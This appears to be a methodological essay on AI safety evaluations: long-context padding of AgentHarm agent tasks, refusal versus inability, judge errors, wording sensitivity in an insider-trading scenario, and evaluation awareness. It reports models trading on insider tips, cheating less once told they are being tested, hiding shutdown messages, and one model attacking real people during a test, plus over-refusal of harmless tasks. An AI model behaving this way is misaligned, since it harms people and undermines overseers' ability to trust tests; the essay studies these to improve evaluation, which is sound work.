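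In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. A grading program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and gave the right personal details. The harm score is based on these checks, with partial credit for passing only some of them. A separate judge model decides whether the agent refused.

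Each harmful task has a benign counterpart on the same topic. In the passport task's counterpart, the agent must find the UK's consular website and report a lost passport by email. The model has little reason to refuse this, so its score on the task mostly reflects ability.

### Four agents with long padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya and colleagues padded 44 of the public tasks. They used the easiest form of each task, which includes detailed instructions and the name of the first tool to call, so that the unpadded tasks would be well within the models' ability. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the type of harm, or other AgentHarm tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came before or after the real task and ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. They also tested GPT-4.1-nano with 800,000 tokens of padding.

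The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harm score | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to about a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Dropped sharply over the same range and reached zero at 200,000 |
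| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's length limit | Rose up to 50,000 tokens, then returned to about its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle | Started low and fell slightly | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

The paper gives two refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, about 10% in the abstract and half of the original 80%, or 40%, in the results section. It plots the rates without listing them in a table, so readers can't tell from the text which is correct. It also says that GPT-4.1-nano's refusals start to rise after 10,000 tokens in one passage and after 50,000 in another. The 10-point fall for DeepSeek-V3.1 is supposedly between no padding and 200,000 tokens, but the paper lists the model's limit as 128,000.

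With 44 tasks, a refusal rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain GPT-4.1-nano's 35-point rise. The paper also reports results for eight categories of harm. For example, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose earlier for fraud than for some other categories, but each category has only five or six tasks, so these differences are much less certain.

The position of the padding makes the main results look worse than they would in some real uses. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Padding before the task is closer to the situation of an agent that receives a new request after hours of logs.

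GPT-4.1-nano's harm score stayed highest with fiction padding, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. The researchers describe higher scores as better performance, but on harmful tasks a higher score means the agent did more harm. Some of the padding could have given the model a reason to refuse, since the other tasks included harmful ones and the related articles covered subjects such as propaganda. Fiction is therefore the closest of the four to a neutral control.

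### Separating refusal from inability

Let r be the refusal rate on harmful tasks, a the average score on the runs without a refusal, and b the average partial credit on the runs with one. Then

harm score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Agents that refuse usually complete little of the task, so their average score on refused tasks, b, is small. The harm score is therefore close to (1 − r) × a, where r is the refusal rate and a is the average score on the other tasks. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest. The formula gives 0.511 × 90.1% = 46.0%, and the actual harm score was 48.4%. The estimate was within 4 percentage points of the actual score for all 15 models they tested with plain requests.

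The benign twins give an estimate of how padding changes a. GPT-4.1-nano's benign score fell from 80% to 40%, so its ability halved. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Together these predict

(0.60 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.80) = 0.32

of the original harm score, close to the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues observed. The extra refusals alone would have left 63% of the original score, and the loss of ability alone would have left 50%. Someone who saw only the harm score might conclude that padding had made the agent three times safer, when most of the drop came from an agent that no longer worked properly.

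This calculation assumes that refusal and ability are independent. Suppose that, with padding, an agent is able to complete 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 40 of the 100. If it refuses the same proportion of the tasks it can do as of those it can't, it completes 24. If it refuses only tasks it would have failed, it completes all 40, and if it refuses exactly the ones it can do, it completes none. The calculation also assumes that padding reduces ability by the same proportion on harmful and benign tasks. The close match for GPT-4.1-nano is consistent with both assumptions but doesn't prove either, because errors in opposite directions could cancel.

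An evaluator who has the results for each task can check the first assumption by comparing each harmful task with its twin. If the agent refuses a harmful task but completes the twin at the same padding length, the refusal probably prevented some harm. If the agent fails the twin, the refusal may have made no difference.

The benign score should also exclude refusals, since otherwise the calculation counts some of them twice. If GPT-4.1-nano had refused in a fifth of its padded benign runs and none of its unpadded ones, its score on the remaining padded runs would be 50% rather than 40%. The predicted harm score would then be 0.39 times the original instead of 0.32 times.

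The same reasoning makes the conflict between the 10% and 40% figures for Grok 4 Fast less important than it looks. At 200,000 tokens the agent completed none of the benign tasks. This shows that it could no longer do the work, so it probably couldn't have completed many harmful tasks whatever its refusal rate. Without the benign score, a reader could take the fall in refusals as a sign that the agent had become more dangerous, or the harm score as a sign that it had become safer.

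A scenario can also hide a model's willingness to do harm by making the harmful option hard to find. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a harmful-action rate of 45.3% when the prompt stated both the relevant facts and the harmful action. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the action, and to 2.8% when it also had to retrieve the facts. A model that never finds the facts has nothing to refuse, so the 2.8% rate doesn't reliably measure restraint. Padding could also lower the rate if it makes the facts harder to find.

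### Writing the benign twins

A twin that is much easier than the harmful task will overstate the agent's ability. *AgentBoundary* (2026) has a useful rule for writing twins, which is to keep the topic, tools, people, workflow and level of detail, and make the smallest change that removes or authorises the harmful result.

Even carefully matched benign tasks are only approximately equivalent to their harmful counterparts. Across the 15 models in the original AgentHarm results, scores on non-refused harmful tasks differed from scores on non-refused benign tasks by up to about 10 points. One reason is that the tasks a model doesn't refuse are a selected group and may be easier or harder than the rest. The ratio of padded to unpadded benign scores is safer to use than the benign score itself, because a constant proportional difference between harmful and benign tasks cancels out.

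The twins still work as intended on newer models without padding. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most models refused almost no benign AgentHarm tasks, with rates of 0.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6% for DeepSeek 3.2. On the harmful tasks, refusal rates ranged from 35.2% to 94.3%.

Results from other agent tests are more mixed. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of long tasks with tools, Mistral Large 3 completed 58% of the unsafe tasks and had an over-refusal rate of 33%, compared with 4% and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mistral Large 3 refused more of the harmless tasks but also completed more of the unsafe ones, so a single count of refusals over both kinds of task would be a poor measure of safety.

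### Refusals with no safety cause

Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training triggered some refusals of their padded prompts. Later work shows that long inputs can make models decline harmless questions too. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models descriptions of an invented universe and asked questions that contained a false premise. The correct response was to point out the mistake.

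| Model | Refusals at 2,000 tokens | Refusals at the longest input tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 90% (128,000 tokens) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 79% (512,000 tokens) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 25% (512,000 tokens) |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 36% (128,000 tokens) |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 15% (128,000 tokens) |

The questions differed between lengths, but the rise also appeared when Eliav asked the same 20 questions at every length. None of the questions was dangerous, and the models probably declined because they couldn't find or confirm the facts among thousands of similar entries. Unrelated padding might therefore have a smaller effect.

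The benign twins also help estimate how much of a rise in refusals is specific to harmful requests. Suppose padding raises refusals from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 20% on the twins. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, so only 15 points of the 35-point rise are specific to harmful requests. This assumes that refusals with other causes are equally common on both kinds of task.

Another check is to sort refusals by the reason the model gives. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* for AgentHarm requests sent to models without tools. Gemma-4-31B declined 77% of the benign requests. In 43% of its replies it cited only the missing tools, which was a reasonable answer, and in 10% it cited only harm. When a different system prompt described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but still supplied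 none, the share citing only missing tools fell to 7%. The total refusal rate fell from 77% to 36%, mainly because the new prompt implied that the model could use tools.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of sorting in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They had GPT-5.5 label refusals as citing ethics, company policy, lack of ability or no reason, and its labels matched those of human coders in 72 of 77 cases. But the method depends on models giving reasons. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, 71% of Llama-3.1-70B's replies to harmful requests were refusals that gave no reason. When a model does give a reason, it may not be the real cause of the refusal.

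### Provider filters and failed requests

Some refusals come from a separate filter, which a company hosting a model may run to block requests before the model answers. In the study of 16 models by Li, Wang and colleagues, such filters returned error messages for 2% of requests.

Hadeliya and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of filters from the models' own behaviour. They accessed GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service and the other models through a reseller, OpenRouter, although one appendix lists GPT-5 under OpenAI's service. If the services apply different filters, part of the difference between models may come from those filters.

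Whether to count a filter's decisions in the score depends on what the evaluator is claiming. A bank buying access to a hosted model would want them included because its customers will use the model with the same filter, while someone studying what the model learned in training would want them left out. In both cases, the evaluator should log filter blocks, timeouts and other errors separately from written refusals. Running an open model locally removes the provider's filter.

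Failed requests also need their own category. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Gemini models, they had to leave out about 16% of the tasks because the service returned an error for tools that took no inputs. Counting those errors as refusals would have made the models look safer.

Bugs in the evaluator's software can also change safety scores. Himelstein and colleagues studied one such bug, in which padding tokens are left unmasked. Evaluators should rule out bugs like this before interpreting a shift in refusals.

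### Late refusals

An agent can refuse after doing part of a task. For example, it might search for a person's address and refuse only when it has to post a threat. Hadeliya and colleagues called a refusal delayed if the agent had already made at least one tool call. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

AgentHarm's refusal judge reads every message from the agent. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the version of the scorer used there counts a run as refused if the judge marks any message as a refusal. A run can therefore count as refused and still have a harm score above zero. In the original AgentHarm results, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.2% of the tasks and averaged 72.2% on the others. Those other tasks contribute only 10.7 percentage points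 of its 14.4% overall harm score, so the refused runs must have averaged about 4%.

An early refusal can also be temporary. *BLINDSPOT* reports that some agents refused an unsafe task at first but completed it later in the same run, and that weaker agents did this more often. A scoring rule that counts any refusal gives these agents credit for a decision they later reversed.

Testing only the first reply takes less computation and often gives similar results. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the share of first replies that were refusals with the share of full runs that ended in one. Across eight open models, the two rates differed by an average of 6 points, and neither was consistently higher. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 7.5% of tasks in the first reply but ended 31.6% of full runs with a refusal. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so timing may not explain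 the whole difference.

Evaluators can avoid most of this ambiguity by recording when the agent refused, which tools it had used by then, and how the run ended. If padding leaves the refusal rate at 80% but moves half the refusals from the first message to the fourth, the rate alone will not show this important change.

### Judges that misread long transcripts

Refusal rates also depend on the judge. Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to judge three of the models, including itself. They judged GPT-5 with GPT-4o and a modified prompt, because GPT-5 often declined by suggesting a harmless alternative and the smaller judge missed these refusals. The change probably made GPT-5's figures more accurate, but harder to compare with the others.

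Their judges read only the exchange about the task, not the padding. This was sensible because safety classifiers often miss harmful content in long texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and loose settings of the same classifier separately. On average, the classifiers detected 73% of the harmful passages in texts of about 250 words and 23% in texts of about 32,000 words. The share of harmless texts they correctly passed hardly changed.

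An error like this can look like an effect of padding on the model. Suppose an agent produces harmful output in 30% of runs at every padding length, and the judge sees the padding. With the detection rates above, and ignoring false alarms, the measured rate would fall from 22% to 7%.

Detection fell mostly because the harmful passage was a small part of the text. When Chen, Wu and Hu filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell by only 18 points. In a further test of six classifiers, removing the surrounding text raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Evaluators can therefore reduce the error by showing the judge only the agent's messages and actions. If the transcript is still long, they can grade it in shorter pieces, though a judge may then miss harm that is clear only across several steps.

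Harm spread over several steps is already hard for judges to catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that monitored a food-ordering agent in commercial use. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers had confirmed, and it missed problems more often when they spanned more turns. This was partly because its grading instructions had no category for most of the confirmed problems.

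A high detection rate on its own doesn't show that a judge works. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct transcripts from a simulated support desk. One judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and flagged 34% to 76% of the transcripts with four types of fault. But these faults didn't change the final reply, so the judge had seen exactly the same text as in the correct transcripts and must have flagged those just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting

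paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty transcripts − flag rate on the matching correct ones

which was zero for this judge. When instructed to check every step, the same model flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 correct transcripts. For a padding study, an evaluator can calculate this figure at each transcript length. If it falls as transcripts get longer, some of the apparent change in the agent comes from the judge.

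### Evidence from newer models and other long-context tests

The four models in *When Refusals Fail* date from 2025, and no direct replication of its padded AgentHarm tests on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper's percentages should therefore not be applied to current models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that long contexts can also weaken the safeguards of agents that work with images.

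The most similar newer test is *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which checks whether 15 models refuse harmful requests less often as contexts grow to 64,000 tokens. Its tasks differ from AgentHarm's, and it counts a reply as unsafe only if the reply fully meets the harmful request. Confused or incomplete replies therefore count as safe, so if models also become less capable in longer contexts, the score could miss a fall in refusals.

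Two benchmarks named LongSafety test safety in long inputs more broadly. One of them, *LongSafety* (2025), has 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses in fewer than 55% of cases, according to an automated evaluator with 92% accuracy. Measuring how much of the problem comes from length requires testing the same cases in a short form as well.

The other benchmark, from *LongSafety* (2024), uses its answer options to distinguish refusal from inability. Each multiple-choice question typically has four options: a failure to understand the task, a failure to find the relevant information, an unsafe response despite awareness of the risk, and a safe response. A wrong answer therefore helps show what went wrong, although choosing a safe option is easier than acting safely. The benchmark also cuts the middle out of any input longer than 32,000 tokens, which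 could remove the passage the question depends on and make a model appear unable to find it.

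## Testing misconduct scenarios for incidental details and signs of a test

Many propensity evaluations use one long scenario. The evaluator gives the model a job at a fictional company, creates an opportunity to do something wrong, and counts how often the model takes it. Every run repeats the same names, dates, sums of money and phrasing, although these details have no bearing on what the model should do. Running the scenario three hundred times can therefore show how much the model's behavior varies by chance, but not whether these details affect it.

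When irrelevant context changes a model's answers on a capability test with hundreds of questions, gains on some questions can offset losses on others, as they often did in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's padded tests. A test with only one scenario has no other results to offset a shift, so any shift directly changes the score.

### One insider trading scenario in 37 versions

In a published scenario about insider trading, the model manages investments for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague shares a tip about an unannounced merger and warns that management would be unhappy if anyone found out the model had traded on it. The evaluator counts how often the model makes the trade anyway.

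Researchers tested seven models on the original scenario and 36 reworded versions, with 300 trials of each. The versions changed the names of people and companies, the punctuation and layout, the wording of sentences, or the whole text. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. The other four models (from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) often did, and their rates varied greatly between versions. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing only the name of the company that employed it had this effect:

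| Company name | Share of trials with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

An evaluator who happened to pick the name Phoenix Asset Management would report a rate of 88% (95% interval about 85% to 92%), while one who picked Meridian Partners would report 43% (about 37% to 49%). Neither interval would reflect the effect of the name, because each evaluator would have used the same name in every run.

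Llama's highest and lowest rates across all 37 versions differed by 88.7 percentage points. With 300 trials per version, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 12 points. All nine types of change that the researchers tried had a significant effect on both Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Changes of wording had the largest effects but are the hardest to interpret, because a rewrite can alter more than the style. One rewrite changed an upcoming merger announcement to an acquisition announcement due the next day. That may make the tip more tempting, in which case the edit did not fully preserve what the scenario measures. Changing the company names gives better evidence, because no name makes insider trading more acceptable.

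The three models that never broke the law may be stable, or the scenario may be too weak to elicit lawbreaking from them under any wording. The researchers caution that these refusals don't establish general robustness. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

The original text produced more violations than the average rewrite in all four models that made the trade. The researchers suggest that the original contains subtle cues that the rewrites removed, or that later models learned the misconduct from the published scenario. In a follow-up, they wrote 200 more versions in four lengths and ran each 100 times. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published text, but in about 1% with much shorter versions. They took this to suggest that publishing a test can create a blind spot around it. But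 violations also rose for rewrites about as long as the original, so memorising the exact text can't fully explain the result. The much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure to make the trade.

### Fourteen models and a handful of prompts

Results from newer models are less clear. In a five-day project in July 2026, researchers made 26 variations of prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone. They tested 14 models, including old Llama models and current leading ones. They found no clear trend for larger models to be more stable or for deeper changes to have larger effects, though they had expected both. A change that made one model look worse on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on other models or tests.

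The project was too small to rule out large effects. It used two original prompts for the honesty test, two for the persuasion test and three for sycophancy, with 20 replies to each original prompt but only four to each variation. For a yes-or-no score, the rate from four replies has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. Even averaged over two prompts, a real shift of 20 points could easily go undetected. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

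The most useful part of the design was a comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt, which serves the same purpose as the noise floor in a padding study. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' responses changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but the pattern was weaker. Wording therefore still seems to matter, but the data don't show which wordings matter or by how much.

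One variation, presenting the request as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. Whether this counts as error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A user who says a situation is hypothetical has given the model information about it, so a different reply is sometimes reasonable.

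### Varying many details at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much larger test in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each setting independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

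Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model that pursues its own goals. They included a threat to replace the model and whether the misconduct would achieve anything. The six non-strategic features included instructions about how to behave and three features that are almost purely about what the context contains: a large amount of irrelevant content, the date of the scenario, and the names of the tags around the model's reasoning.

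The researchers measured effects as changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which makes rare and common misconduct easier to compare. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 33% to 50%. Renaming Llama's employer from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management multiplied the odds of insider trading by ten.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The four features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals, an instruction not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. A sensible model should respond to most of these. Irrelevant content, dates and tag names were not among the four, so the similar result for the two groups doesn't mean that trivial details mattered as much as motives.

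That result is somewhat reassuring about irrelevant details, but only on average. Järviniemi and colleagues estimated these effects by pooling several models and all 11 settings, so opposite effects in different settings could cancel out. An evaluator who wants to rely on one setting still has to test its details.

### Scenarios tuned until they produce misconduct

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misconduct in the first drafts of their scenarios, and had to adjust the settings until some appeared. They believe this is common in research on misaligned behaviour, and it creates a problem they call circular analysis. If a researcher keeps changing a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misconduct will probably fall. Part of the fall may only be regression to the mean, because the researcher selected a version whose details happened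 to produce misconduct in combination.

Tests that pad a scenario with irrelevant text can mislead if the evaluator chose the original wording for its high misconduct rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 unpadded wordings whose misconduct rates average 10%, and keeps the one with a rate of 30%. Adding any passage may disturb whatever raised its rate, so the rate is likely to move back towards 10%. The evaluator could then conclude that padding makes models behave better, when it would have had no average effect on the other 19 wordings.

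To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. A padding study would similarly adjust the scenario on a random mix of padded and unpadded prompts, then measure the effect in new runs. The same selection problem may also help explain why the original insider trading text produced more violations than its rewrites, though the published results can't confirm it.

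### Context that signals a test

Some details matter because they suggest to the model that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic gave 43% of its Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to require that the awareness shaped a real choice, so these percentages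 should be lower than if every passing suspicion counted. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

An evaluator can measure how a sign of a test affects a model's behaviour by adding one and comparing the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

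### Separating the format of a test from its content

Tests usually look different from ordinary requests. They have numbered options, fixed templates and tidy wording, so a model that appears to recognise a test may only be reacting to its layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing them:

| | Written to test a model | Written by someone who wants help |
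|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from standard tests | User requests rewritten as test questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue test | Ordinary user requests |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B using only the usual comparison of standard test questions with ordinary requests of similar length. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests. Making the requests more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to detect the template rather than the tone or purpose. When the training data included all four groups, the error fell to 7.2%. That probe may still have learned to recognise the prompts' sources, since each group of test prompts came from different sources than the user requests.

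Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four groups to test what open models say about a prompt. They first asked 37 models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.714 and humans scored 0.819, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the four groups, where format doesn't reveal the answer, the best score was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. It recognised nearly all the test prompts in benchmark format, but also mistook nearly all the rewritten user requests for tests.

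Nayan and colleagues examined whether signs of a test change safety behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without added framing. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the reply lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%.

Those two messages are close to opposites but had nearly the same effect. If recognising a test had made the models more careful, being told the situation was real should not have done the same. Perhaps both messages made the request seem more serious. Two other framings left average compliance at 18.1%, so extra text alone is a less likely explanation. The researchers also ran identical harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by only 0.14 points on average. That check measures noise in the software and grading, but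 it doesn't replace a visible neutral control, which here would be a sentence of the same length about something unrelated.

The choice of judge had a large effect on these findings. When a language model graded the replies, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant change. A search for typical refusal phrases found a significant change in only one combination.

In a separate test, Nayan and colleagues gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of tasks, described as either real or hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was described as hypothetical, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. A rise in ambiguous replies made up nearly all the difference. Reporting only the refusal rate would make the hypothetical framing look more dangerous than the data show.

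A model's skill at spotting tests also does not show how much its behaviour will change. The researchers compared six measures of evaluation awareness and related behaviour and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at recognising test conversations tended to change their compliance less when the framing of harmful requests changed (a correlation of −0.79). The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

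Evidence suggests that discarding every run in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test would leave part of the problem in place. In an analysis of about 32,000 runs from six leading or nearly leading models, signs of a test in the prompt predicted shifts in refusal more reliably than mentions of a test in the reasoning did. No single added clause had a significant effect after correction for the number tried, but the combined results were consistent with small effects adding up. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that recognising a test caused the shifts. Discarding runs could also bias the result, because the runs in which a model reflects on its situation may be the ones in which it would have behaved better anyway.

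### When padding reveals the test

Padding a misconduct test with artificial text gives the evaluator control over length and content, but it can also make the scenario unrealistic. An assistant deployed in a real office is unlikely to find 10,000 tokens of made-up words above an email from its manager. A model that recognises this as a sign of a test may behave better, and the evaluator might wrongly attribute the drop in misconduct to distraction.

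Padding could also increase misconduct. If a scenario looks staged, surrounding it with ordinary emails may keep the model from suspecting a test.

A two-by-two comparison can help separate recognition from other effects. It crosses padding with an explicit statement that the model is in a test:

1. Write a line that announces a test, like the one in peralice's experiment, and a neutral line of the same length, such as a remark that the environment belongs to the invoicing department.
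2. Run the scenario with each line, both with and without padding. Put the line next to the task, after any padding, so that the padding can't bury it.
3. Compare the effect of padding under the neutral line with its effect under the line that announces a test.

If padding works only by revealing the test, it should do little once the model already knows. If it works only by distraction, it should have a similar effect in both cases. Suppose that under the neutral line, padding lowers misconduct from 40% to 20%. That multiplies the odds by 0.375. Under the other line, the unpadded rate is 10%, and the two explanations predict different padded rates:

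| Line next to the task | Unpadded | Padded, if padding only distracts | Padded, if padding only reveals the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Announces a test | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The comparison has to use odds or a similar scale. In percentage points, distraction alone would lower the rate by 20 points in one row and 6 in the other, which looks like a different effect even though the odds change by the same factor in both. The evaluator also needs enough runs to tell 4% from 10%. With 300 runs in each condition, the standard error of a rate near 10% is about 1.7 points, which is adequate for this example but not for much rarer misconduct.

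The comparison is of little use unless the announcement also changes the model's behaviour. It would suit a model like Fable 5.2, which cheated much less often when it learned of the test. The announcement made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which could mean that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, or that it had already recognised this one. In either case, padding could hardly have improved its behaviour by revealing the test, though it might still have changed its behaviour by hiding the signs of one.

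Intermediate results are harder to interpret. A padded rate of 7% in the bottom row could mean that padding does a little of both, or that distraction has a smaller effect on a model that is already cautious. The assumption that distraction multiplies the odds equally in both rows is convenient but unproven. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from a suspicion it forms by itself, just as stating that a situation was real made Nayan and colleagues' models more cautious. Because the comparison uses only one scenario, the evaluator should repeat it with several passages and versions of the incidental details.

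The comparison also can't show how the model would behave in real use, because all four conditions are tests. Leaving out the announcement doesn't make the model believe the situation is real. AISI faced this limit when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour. It had also tried only a limited number of scenarios.

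More realistic contexts, ideally sampled from real use, reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real deployment. They still list evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios among the limitations. An evaluator could check padding the same way, by asking the model to sort padded test transcripts from real ones, and drop any passages that give the test away.

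Misconduct can be harmful even when the model believes it is in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

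## Estimating how much of the score variance comes from context

An evaluator who runs a test in several contexts can see how much the score varies between them. It is harder to estimate how much uncertainty the choice of context adds to the final score, compared with the choice of items and with chance. That estimate determines whether the next thousand model calls should go to new items, new contexts or repeated runs.

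Educational testers answer this kind of question with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It suits tests in which a score depends on several things, such as which essay question a student gets and which examiner marks the essay.

### Facets and universes

A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different. The essay question and the examiner are facets of a writing test. The facets of a padded refusal test include the item, the padding passage and the judge. The model is the object of measurement, the thing the score describes.

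Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, describes an investigator, Smith, who would accept a score from any rater on any essay prompt, so the two facets, raters and prompts, are crossed. In a crossed refusal test, every item runs in every context. If each item had only one context of its own, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a low refusal rate came from the request or the context. Brennan also stresses that Smith decides which prompts and raters belong to the universe, because the theory doesn't define it. An evaluator likewise decides which contexts belong to the universe.

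*Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if researchers want to generalize beyond the conditions they observed, and fixed if the study includes every condition or they don't need to generalize. A bank that will always use the same system prompt can treat that prompt as fixed. Its customers will upload different documents every day, so the documents are a random facet, and the evaluator needs a sample of them. Ten passages picked because they looked disruptive would not represent ordinary documents, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

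### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator records 1 when a model refuses a harmful request and 0 when it doesn't. A crossed test lets the evaluator write each result as a sum:

result = overall rate + item effect + context effect + item-by-context effect + residual

Each effect averages to zero across the universe, and its variance is called a variance component. Here is an invented example with a refusal rate near 80%.

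| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.04 | 20 points | The model refuses some requests more often than others, whatever the context |
| Context | 0.0025 | 5 points | Some contexts raise or lower refusals across all requests |
| Item-by-context | 0.02 | 14 points | A context changes refusals of particular requests |
| Residual | 0.10 | 32 points | The model answers the same prompt differently on another run |

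The components add up to 0.1625, close to the variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 expected for a yes-or-no result with a rate of 80%. Context makes up only 1.5% of the total, which looks negligible.

It matters much more once the evaluator averages the results. For N items, C contexts and R repeats of each item in each context,

variance of the average = item/N + context/C + item-by-context/(N × C) + residual/(N × C × R)

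Only the number of contexts divides the context component, so extra items and repeats don't reduce it.

Suppose the evaluator can afford 2,000 calls, and runs 500 items in one context, four times each. The variance is

0.04/500 + 0.0025/1 + 0.02/500 + 0.10/2,000 = 0.00267

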